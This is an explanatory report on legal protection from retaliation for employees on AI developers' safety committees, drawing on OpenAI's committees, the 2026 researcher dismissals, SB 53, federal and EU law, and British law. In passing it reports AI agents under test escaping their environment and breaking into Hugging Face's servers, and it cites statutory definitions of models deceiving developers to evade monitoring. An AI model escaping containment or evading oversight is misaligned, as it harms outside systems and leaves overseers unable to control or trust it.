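# Legal protection against retaliation for employees on AI developers' safety committees

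## What are AI developers' safety committees, and how can a member be punished?

A safety committee at an artificial intelligence (AI) developer is a standing body that reviews, advises on or makes decisions about whether to train a model, use it internally or release it. Developers set up these committees because their most capable models carry risks that ordinary product testing misses, such as helping someone make biological weapons or break into computer systems. Some committees consist of employees, and others of board directors who earn their living elsewhere.

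Delaying a release can reduce an AI developer's revenue and help its rivals, and an employee on a safety committee who argues for delay depends on that company for salary, shares and promotion. Many countries already give special legal protection to people in comparable positions, such as workplace health and safety representatives. Whether similar protection would suit AI developers depends first on what powers their committees have and how a company can penalize their members.

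### OpenAI's two committees

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a committee of each kind. Its Safety Advisory Group consists of employees, whom OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls "internal safety leaders." The group gets its powers from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks from its models.

Under that policy, staff test a model before deployment and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The group reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and the risk that would remain. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the protections inadequate and propose stronger ones.

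The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot, in the policy's word, "filibuster". The group does make the final decision on whether a doubtful case falls under the policy.

Leadership also appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership then decides whether to reappoint them. The membership rules give no grounds or procedure for removing a member mid-term, and they offer no assurance about the member's ordinary job. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a dissenting member may not actually be casting a vote. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning, but the policy does not commit it to recording what each member argued. A member who later had to prove that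 she objected might have to rely on emails and colleagues' memories.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now consists only of directors, but it originally included employees as well. OpenAI (2024) announced in May 2024 that its board had formed the committee to make recommendations to the full board, and that four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, would lead it. Five senior employees also sat on it, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. By September 2024, Altman had left the committee and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair. Fortune (2024) listed the other members as the chief executive of Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. The reformed committee also gained the power to delay a model's launch, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more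 power and no Sam Altman*.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the operating company, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. Christiano, a government adviser on AI standards, once led alignment research at OpenAI. The Foundation describes the committee as a part of its board that oversees safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review leadership's decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

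These rules may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Committees at other developers

At other companies, too, some bodies advise and others make binding decisions, although few resemble OpenAI's. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) described several as they stood that year. Microsoft's Aether committee advised the company's leadership on AI. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, had an Institutional Review Committee that oversaw its human rights policy and played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Meta's Oversight Board made binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, not about the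 release of Meta's models.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has brought in outside reviewers. In the autumn of 2026 it agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, "employee-like access" to its offices and internal tools, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Anthropic can end that access, but it cannot dismiss the reviewers because METR employs them.

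### Why employees are more exposed than directors

If OpenAI dropped Kolter from its committee, he would lose influence and perhaps some standing, but he would still be a professor. A member of the Safety Advisory Group has no such outside job to fall back on. The leadership that receives her advice also appointed her to the group, and it heads the hierarchy that sets her pay and decides what she works on. Directors are legally in the opposite position, because a board supervises and can ordinarily replace the chief executive.

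Outside members also lose little by resigning in protest. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, announced without consulting its AI ethics board that it would develop Taser-equipped drones for schools, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned, as Schuett and colleagues recount. An employee who resigns in protest gives up a salary and any shares not yet earned. But a company can dissolve an outside body, as Google did when it closed an external advisory council one week after announcing it, amid objections to some of its members. Outside members may also know less about the company's work, since Schuett and colleagues point out that many directors work part-time and rely on management for information. Employees are therefore likely to be both the members best placed to notice that a test went wrong and the ones the company can most easily hurt.

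### The forms retaliation can take

The most direct punishment is dismissal. Employment in most of the United States is "at will", meaning that an employer may dismiss someone for any reason or none unless a statute or contract forbids it. An employer that does give a reason can easily cite a breach of confidentiality, because safety staff handle secrets every day. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner disputed the allegation and said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

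Shares may matter more than salary to a well-paid researcher. AI developers commonly grant equity that "vests", or becomes the employee's own, in instalments over several years. A dismissed employee usually forfeits any unvested equity. Even vested equity has not always been secure. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a court affidavit that departing staff had to sign strict confidentiality agreements to keep equity they had already earned. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports his account and adds that Altman at first denied knowing about the agreements, though documents with his signature later surfaced.

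Other penalties let the employee keep her job and are harder to recognise. OpenAI's leadership could remove a troublesome member of the Safety Advisory Group by letting her one-year term expire, without giving a reason. It could also keep her in the group but withhold information from her. The group works from reports that other staff prepare, so a member who receives them late, or learns of a launch after leadership has decided on it, has little influence despite her title. A former employee told Obsolete that even inside OpenAI, details of safety procedures were "very siloed".

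Reassignment is the most ambiguous form of punishment, because fast-growing companies reorganise often and can easily pass off a punitive transfer as a routine one. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from head of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role in 2025 and cheerfully announced that he had become an intern on a healthcare team. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). None of this is evidence that OpenAI punished anyone.

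Finally, a company can damage a member's job prospects elsewhere. It can give a bad reference, or say publicly that the member mishandled sensitive information. Every employer in the industry guards its model designs, so such a statement may deter others from hiring the member, whether or not it is true.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. Financial Express reported that the three later addressed an open letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. Press accounts describe them as researchers and do not identify any of them as a committee member.

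In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examine its records, and Korbak was their main technical contact. Balesni was working across companies to preserve "monitorability", the ability of humans to follow a model's reasoning and catch misbehaviour. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development so that safety work can catch up, and more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for it.

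In September an article appeared about the design of OpenAI's new model, Astra, and the company began looking for a leak. Its security team asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher then at Redwood. About a week later, OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

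Their accounts of those meetings differ in detail. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings about monitorability. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email inbox. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake she told the executive at once. The three also denied being the source of the article. They said they had dealt with outsiders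 in coordination with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

OpenAI rejects this version. In a statement of 9 October, it said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also said that it agreed with the letter's recommendation on monitorability and was committed to outside assessors. Associated Press (2026) noted that the company was no more specific about the reasons. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI later told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond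 their work with an outside evaluation group. Wang alleged that people inside the company were hearing "vague rumors" meant to discredit the three.

The public record does not settle who is right, and OpenAI holds almost all the evidence that could. Companies ordinarily question staff when they investigate a leak after a damaging article, and disappearing messages would worry any security team. But the company also removed three prominent internal critics on one afternoon and, by their account, never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Both security concerns and the researchers' criticism could have influenced the decision. Even the dismissed researchers are unsure of the motive. Balesni later said that part of him hoped it was a botched investigation, "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

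On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Altman eleven sets of questions to answer by 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them, and whether OpenAI has fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. In the letter, they cited the New York Times's report that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, and a safety committee member who votes for delay should expect the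 same answer.

Wang said she worried that employees would now be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on. OpenAI staff who believe the dismissals were punishment have reason to keep quiet even if they are wrong, and the company can do little to correct them if it cannot or will not publish its evidence.

### How common is retaliation?

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers thirty whistleblowers in fifteen industries, with cases dating from 1978 to 2020. Between 57% and 67% of them suffered retaliation. Seventeen certainly did, and there was too little information to tell whether three others did. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), ahead of unjust dismissal (20–30%). Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

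Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American support organisation. Their result therefore does not mean that anyone who speaks up has a two-in-three chance of punishment. An engineer whose manager thanks her and fixes the fault is less likely to become notable than one whose employer hounds her out, which pushes the rate up. The lists also leave out people whom an employer silenced before anyone heard of them, which pushes the rate down. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only successful reports and favours famous ones. Nobody knows how large these biases are, so nobody can correct for them. The sample is also small. Even if it were representative, seventeen cases of retaliation out of thirty would give a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 73%.

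Half of the thirty first reported inside their organisation, which is roughly what a committee member does when she votes against a release, but at least 83% eventually went to someone outside. A member who votes no without reporting outside has done something less dramatic, so her risk could be lower. It could equally be higher, since opposing launches is a recurring part of her role and her managers always know who did it.

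### A test case, and the legal terms it needs

To compare legal rules, suppose that a safety committee of seven employees votes on whether to release a model. One member votes to delay. Six weeks later the company dismisses her, and she loses $0.5 million in annual pay and $2.5 million in unvested equity. Her committee is more formal than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, where the chair decides, but this simplification lets us ask whether her vote affected the decision. If the other six split evenly, hers was a *pivotal vote*, one that changes the committee's decision given how the others voted. If five of the six favoured release, her vote did not change the decision, but it may have annoyed her managers just as much.

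The first legal issue is whether the dismissal was *retaliation*, meaning any disadvantage imposed on a person because of a protected act or role. British and Australian law often calls this victimisation. The six-week gap suggests retaliation, but the legal test is why the company acted, and timing alone rarely proves that. If the company had kept her on but cut her bonus or her access to test results, she would have suffered a *detriment*, a disadvantage short of dismissal.

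The law can protect a disclosure or a role. *Disclosure protection* applies when someone reports specified information to a specified recipient, and most whistleblower laws work this way. *Role protection* applies because someone holds a post or performs its functions, whether or not they have reported anything. The difference could decide the committee member's case, because she voted in a meeting on evidence that everyone present had already seen, and so may have disclosed nothing.

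She may also struggle to prove that the company dismissed her because of her vote. The vote may have angered her managers, but the company may also have discovered that she sent a confidential file to her home address. A person who sues must normally prove her claim. Under a *reversed burden of proof*, once she has shown certain basic facts, such as the vote and the dismissal that followed, the company must prove that it had a lawful reason. Laws also differ on how large a part the vote must have played in the dismissal. A demanding rule would require her to show that she would have kept her job had it not been for the vote. Under a *contributing factor* test, it is enough that the vote played some part, even if the confidential file did too.

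All of this happens after she has lost her job. *Prior authorisation* applies earlier, by allowing the company to dismiss a protected person only after an outside body or her fellow representatives consent. *Interim relief* is a temporary order that keeps her employed or paid until the case is decided. It matters more here than in most workplaces because, by the time a court hears her claim, millions of people could be using the model she wanted to delay.

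## Does current AI law protect a committee member's vote?

The main AI laws in the United States and Europe protect employees who report dangers or violations, but they do not mention votes on safety committees. Whether such a law would help the dismissed member in the test case therefore depends on whether she did more than vote to delay the release, for example whether she also recorded her dissent and her reasons or reported the danger to a regulator. California's law matters most, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there.

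### Which employees California covers

In September 2025 California's governor signed the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It also forbids every "frontier developer" from retaliating against some of the people who report problems. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

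The ban protects "covered employees", defined in the statute as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone, or deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. A member of a committee that judges whether a model is too dangerous to release easily fits this definition. She should fit it even if she spends most of her week as a lawyer or product manager, because her committee work makes her responsible for assessing the risk. A member of a committee that reviews only copyright or bias would probably not qualify.

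An outside director such as Kolter is not an employee, so the ban does not protect him. Early drafts covered board members, corporate officers and contractors, but lawmakers removed these groups in the first days of September 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that lawmakers also removed protection for outside evaluation organisations at the last minute.

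Commentators disagree about whether the company's other employees are protected, such as an engineer who ran the tests and briefed the committee. Ganz and Koch, who work on protection for AI whistleblowers, wrote that every employee can report violations of SB 53 without fear of retaliation. The Public Press reported that only staff in critical safety roles have protection. The statute supports Ganz and Koch, although the engineer's protection comes from an older law. The new ban on retaliation, in Section 1107.1(a) of the Labor Code, applies only to covered employees. But subdivision (j) preserves Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, and mentions the right of "employees who are not covered employees" to report violations of SB 53. The engineer is therefore protected if she reports that the company broke the law. If she believes that the model is dangerous but the company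 has broken no law, neither section protects her, and to that extent the Public Press is right.

### What a member must disclose, and to whom

SB 53 protects a covered employee who discloses information that she has reasonable cause to believe shows either a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

The first route is narrow. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition would therefore exclude a cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage if a human hacker directed it with a model's help.

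Many ordinary safety disputes also fall outside California's law. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Whoever is right, a warning about child safety would rarely meet California's definition of catastrophic risk, because chatbots that harm children usually harm them one at a time.

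Under SB 53, covered employees may report a danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as "foreseeable and material", even if no harm has occurred yet. A committee member doesn't have to predict the disaster correctly, since she needs only reasonable cause for her belief. The San Francisco Public Press classed employees who speak up before any harm has occurred as "not protected", which would make the law useless to a safety committee, whose purpose is to act before a release. Its report seems to have confused two definitions. Three of the four "critical safety incidents" do generally require actual harm, but that list determines which employees the law covers, not what they may report.

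The second route, reporting a violation, is often more promising because it has no casualty threshold. SB 53 requires a large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, to follow its own published safety framework. That framework must describe how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. So if the company promised in its framework to run a biological test and skipped it, a member who points this out is reporting a violation of state law, even if she cannot show that anyone would have died.

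This route also has gaps, some of which the company controls. OpenAI's framework allows leadership to accept any remaining risk, so leadership does not break the framework merely by overruling the Safety Advisory Group. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 protects reports that the developer "has violated" the law, which describes the test already skipped when the committee votes but not an unlawful release that is still planned.

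SB 53 also protects the member only if she reports to the state Attorney General, federal authorities, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators. Korbak, who wrote that OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, would probably have no claim under SB 53 for those conversations. The list also omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must report safety incidents to it. An employee who reports to that office would need to rely on Section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency but only if they concern a violation of law.

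### The vote, the dissent and the report

If the member in the test case only raised her hand to vote, her colleagues would learn what she wants the company to do, but a court could easily conclude that she disclosed no information. SB 53 would then not protect her, even if the company admitted that it dismissed her because of how she voted.

A committee member has a stronger claim if she explained her vote to the rest of the committee. The other six members are presumably also covered employees, and a committee that reviews releases has authority to investigate problems even if it cannot block a launch. The company could reply that everyone in the room had already seen the test results, but the California Supreme Court rejected this kind of argument in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023). In that case, a nightclub worker lost her job after complaining to the owner about unpaid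 wages, and the court held that Section 1102.5 protects a report even if the recipient already knows about the violation. SB 53 also refers to "disclosing" information, so courts would probably read it the same way.

A written dissent is safer than a spoken one because it can identify the danger, cite the tests and show who received it. The member may have to write and send it herself, since OpenAI's framework, for example, does not require a record of what each person argued. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. An anonymous report will do little to hide her identity if her colleagues have just heard her make the same points.

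SB 53 most clearly protects a committee member who writes to the Attorney General, but only from retaliation for the letter. If she votes for delay on Monday, writes to the Attorney General on Tuesday, and loses her job six weeks later, the company could argue that it dismissed her for the vote. The statute lets a developer escape liability by proving that it would have acted anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons", so a judge would have to decide whether anger at a safety vote is a legitimate reason. I expect most judges would resist that conclusion, but the wording does not rule it out.

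Section 1102.5 fills two of these gaps if the release would be illegal. It prohibits retaliation because an employer believes that someone *may* disclose a violation, so it would apply if the company dismissed her to stop her from going to the Attorney General. It also protects employees who refuse to participate in an activity that would violate the law, and a vote against an unlawful release looks much like such a refusal. But the section does not apply if she thinks the release is dangerous but lawful.

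### When raising concerns is the job

A company could also argue that whistleblower law protects people who go beyond their job duties, and that a safety committee member who raises a concern is only doing her job. American courts have accepted versions of this argument.

The best-known case is *Garcetti v. Ceballos*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2006. Richard Ceballos, a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles, wrote a memo arguing that a police search warrant rested on serious misstatements, and said his superiors then punished him. The court ruled against him five to four, holding that the First Amendment does not protect public employees from discipline for statements they make as part of their official duties. The ruling does not bind private companies, because the First Amendment restricts only government.

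Private employers can invoke a similar doctrine called the "manager rule". In 1996 a federal appeals court heard the case of a personnel director who had warned her company that it might be breaking wage laws. The court held that her warning was not protected, because monitoring compliance was her job and she had not stepped outside that role. Some limit is sensible, because a compliance officer who flags problems every week could otherwise present almost any later discipline as retaliation. But the rule also withholds protection from the people a company has asked to look for problems. In 2015 another federal appeals court refused to apply the rule to discrimination complaints, partly for this reason.

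Perversely, a safety committee member whose role is to object would not be protected for doing so, even though an engineer from another team who happened to attend the meeting and objected might be.

In California the problem is probably small. Section 1102.5 applies whether or not disclosing the information is part of the employee's job. SB 53's own ban on retaliation has no such wording. A company could argue that lawmakers left it out on purpose, but that argument is weak because the ban covers only people whose job is to deal with safety risks and protects their reports to managers and colleagues. If the ban excluded reports made as part of that job, it would protect few internal reports. The Legislature also instructed courts to construe SB 53 liberally.

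The federal Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 defines a whistleblower to include someone who reports to her employer as part of her job duties. A similar clause in an AI law would spare a committee member from having to argue in court that such reports are protected.

### Protection in other states

The table compares California's two laws with New York's general whistleblower law, the bill before Congress and the European Union's Whistleblower Directive.

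| Law | Who it covers | What the report must concern | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can act |
| California, Section 1102.5 | All employees | A violation of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can act |
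| New York, Section 740 | Current and former employees, some contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors, public bodies |
| Federal bill (not enacted) | Current and former employees, contractors | A violation of federal law, a security vulnerability, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues who can act |
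| EU Directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, directors | A breach of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | Internal reporting channels, authorities, in limited cases the public |

New York's general whistleblower law, Section 740 of the Labor Law, comes closest to protecting the vote itself. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the RAISE Act, New York's counterpart to SB 53, leaves AI whistleblowers to rely on this general law. Section 740 requires no minimum number of deaths, and it applies whether or not the employee was acting within her job duties. It also protects an employee who "objects to" a dangerous activity, policy or practice, separately from one who discloses it. A vote to delay a release because the model endangers the public is an objection in the ordinary sense. The company could argue that a release still under discussion is not yet an activity or policy,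 but this argument seems weak if managers had already planned the launch.

Employment claims usually fall under the law of the state where the person works, so a committee member in San Francisco could not simply choose New York's law. Members of the same committee who work in different states could therefore cast the same vote and have different rights.

Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of legal violations, and they name New York as the exception. Illinois is another exception because, since January 2025, its Whistleblower Act has also covered good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, including reports to a supervisor or board member. A reasoned dissent sent to the board would fit that description well, but a vote cast without explanation would not.

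Connecticut extends free-speech rights to employees of private companies. In *Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors* (2015), a manager whose job included property valuations had complained internally about errors in them. The state's Supreme Court declined to follow *Garcetti* under the state constitution and held that such speech can be protected if it concerns serious wrongdoing or threats to health and safety. A member's arguments in committee could qualify, but it is less clear that the vote would. In *Nevada Commission on Ethics v. Carrigan* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a legislator's vote is an exercise of the legislature's power and not the legislator's own speech. A company could make the same argument about a committee vote that helps decide what the company does.

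Other states have tried and failed to pass AI-specific rules. A Utah bill would have given whistleblowers at AI developers a right to sue, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### The federal bill

Under a federal law, a member's protection would not depend on where they work. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and the U.S. Senate's *S. 1792* (2025) lists three Democratic and two other Republican co-sponsors. The House version is H.R. 3460. The bill is appealing because it covers dangers that no law yet forbids. In a 2024 open letter, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not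 help them because the risks they feared were not illegal.

The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The phrase comes from the law that protects federal civil servants, and Sayidali and colleagues say that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. Their example is an employee who warned the government that OpenAI's model might break out of its test environment, as it did in the Hugging Face attack. She would need reason to fear more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage under SB 53, but a serious and concrete threat to other companies' systems might be enough under the federal standard.

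The bill also counts a danger only if the company has failed to respond to it appropriately, a condition that a committee member would find hard to meet. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object that no other federal whistleblower law contains such a test and that a company could point to any response, however cosmetic. Their criticism applies especially to the test case, because the committee meeting at which the member speaks is itself the company's response. If the committee outvotes her, the company can say that seven qualified people considered her warning and most of them disagreed, and this defence is stronger the more respectable the committee looks.

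The bill has another gap for committee members in California, because it covers only violations of federal law. A member who reports that her employer broke SB 53 by ignoring its safety framework has not reported an "AI violation" under the bill, though she would still have her state-law claims. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add violations of state AI laws. They also propose protecting people who refuse orders they reasonably believe would break the law, a protection federal civil servants already have. This would help a member whose manager orders her to sign a false safety report, but not one who votes against a lawful release, because nobody has ordered her to break the law.

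Congress has not passed the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical provisions as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley also tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The original bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still pressing to add chip-export rules to the defence bill at the start of December, so its final contents were not settled.

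If the whistleblower provisions do not pass by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. The change in control need not hurt the bill, which has sponsors from both parties.

Congress could also weaken California's existing protections. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing their own requirements on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast notes that Trahan's November revision would let more protective state laws stand. If the bill passed without that revision, SB 53 might keep its ban on retaliation but lose its requirement that developers follow a published framework. Committee members would then have fewer violations to report and would have to rely more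 on the protection for reporting catastrophic danger.

### The European Union

The EU protects more kinds of people than California or the federal bill. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers workers, contractors, shareholders and members of management and supervisory bodies, including non-executives, so an outside director on a safety committee qualifies. Each member state applies the directive through national law. Since August 2026, the directive has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

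The report must concern a breach, and danger alone is not enough. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", so a member who believes that a model is being released with a serious unmitigated risk can often describe the danger as a breach. The directive also covers potential breaches that are very likely to occur, which avoids the problem with SB 53's past tense. The member needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true.

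How a committee member speaks up matters more in Europe. The directive protects people who report through designated internal channels or to a public authority, and in limited circumstances those who go public. A remark in a committee meeting may not count as using an internal channel, even if it is clear and her colleagues asked for her opinion. National laws vary, but a cautious member would send her dissent to the company's whistleblowing office as well as to the committee.

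Ganz and Koch suggest that some American employees could take their concerns to the EU's AI Office, which has opened a whistleblowing channel, if no expert American authority exists. They cite a survey in which every respondent from a frontier AI company had little or no confidence that government would understand and act on their concerns, but they do not say how many people answered. Reporting to the AI Office would be risky for a committee member in San Francisco, because it is neither the California Attorney General nor a US federal authority, so SB 53 would not protect the report.

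### Disclosure protection and role protection

Even a perfectly drafted disclosure law would leave some of the most useful votes unprotected. Such a law covers members who report a violation or a specific danger, such as a model that can help build a weapon. Suppose a member instead votes for delay because the company has tested the model for only a week and she does not know whether it is safe. She cannot honestly report a specific danger, because her objection is that the company has not looked hard enough to find one. If the company's framework sets no minimum testing period, she cannot report a violation either. The law would therefore not protect her from retaliation for asking for more tests.

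A company may also penalize a member for something she has not yet done. For example, OpenAI's leadership could decline to reappoint a member of the Safety Advisory Group because it expects her to oppose the next release. She would have made no disclosure, and perhaps cast no vote, so the company would not be punishing a protected act.

Role protection would cover both situations. SB 53 already identifies covered employees by their responsibility for assessing and managing safety risks, but it protects them only when they disclose information. Lawmakers could close much of the gap by also forbidding retaliation against these employees for carrying out those responsibilities in good faith. The company would still need to be able to discipline a member who did the work badly, and courts would sometimes struggle to distinguish poor judgement from judgement the company disliked.

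Companies' main argument against broader whistleblower rights in California has little force against this change. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the Public Press that developers feared for their trade secrets and worried that employees would abuse the protections to draw them into public disputes. Those concerns are reasonable for disclosures to outsiders, but a vote in a confidential meeting reveals no trade secrets, because everyone who learns of it already works for the company.

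## How does the law protect members of workplace health and safety committees?

British law protects members of workplace safety committees from retaliation for doing committee work, whether or not they have disclosed anything. On these committees, which are common in factories, hospitals and warehouses, managers and workers' representatives discuss accidents, equipment and working methods. An employer must set one up if at least two union-appointed safety representatives ask for it in writing. This protection is the closest statutory model for protecting members of an AI developer's safety committee, although Parliament designed it for dangers to workers, not to the public.

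British law also applies directly to part of the industry, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and OpenAI and Anthropic employ researchers there.

### What sections 44 and 100 protect

Under section 100 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a dismissal is automatically unfair if the main reason for it is that the employee performed, or proposed to perform, "any functions" as a member of a safety committee. The employer cannot defend such a dismissal as a reasonable response. Section 44 applies the same rule to detriments. Both sections also protect safety representatives and anyone the employer has designated to reduce health and safety risks at work. A later *Amendment of the Employment Rights Act 1996* extended this protection to candidates in elections for safety representative.

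The committee member doesn't have to show that she reported a breach of the law or a specific danger, or even that she had good grounds for concern. If her committee decides by vote, voting is one of her functions. A member who votes for delay because she thinks one week of testing is too short therefore has the same protection as one who has found a dangerous fault. The words "proposed to perform" also help a member if the company removes her after she announces how she will vote. They help less if her managers only guessed how she would vote, because she may not have proposed anything yet.

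The protection starts on the first day of employment, whereas most unfair dismissal claims have long required two years' service. *Harvest Press Limited v McCaffrey*, a case note by the trade union law firm Thompsons, gives the example of two employees who lost their jobs within three months of starting. Protection from the first day matters at AI developers because they have grown so quickly that many of their safety staff are recent hires.

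British employment tribunals interpret "detriment" broadly. According to Walden's *Safety victimisation*, a review of the early cases, it probably means no more than putting the employee at a disadvantage. One tribunal held that a temporary transfer could be a detriment, as could a suspension and a final written warning. An employer can also break the rule by deliberately leaving someone out of a pay rise or promotion. Most of the subtler penalties an AI developer could impose, such as moving a member to a minor project or cutting her equity grant, would easily fit this definition. Declining to reappoint her to the committee because of her votes probably would too.

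The two sections set different standards for the employer's motive. Under section 100, the committee work must be the only or principal reason for the dismissal. Section 44 requires only that the employer acted "on the ground" of that work. In 2011, the Court of Appeal interpreted the same phrase in whistleblower law and held that an employer is liable if the disclosure had more than a trivial influence on its decision. If tribunals read section 44 the same way, a company would break the law by cutting a member's bonus partly because of her vote, but might not by dismissing her partly for that reason. In the test case, the member would lose her section 100 claim if the tribunal decided that the company dismissed her mainly for sending the confidential file home, even if her vote was also a reason.

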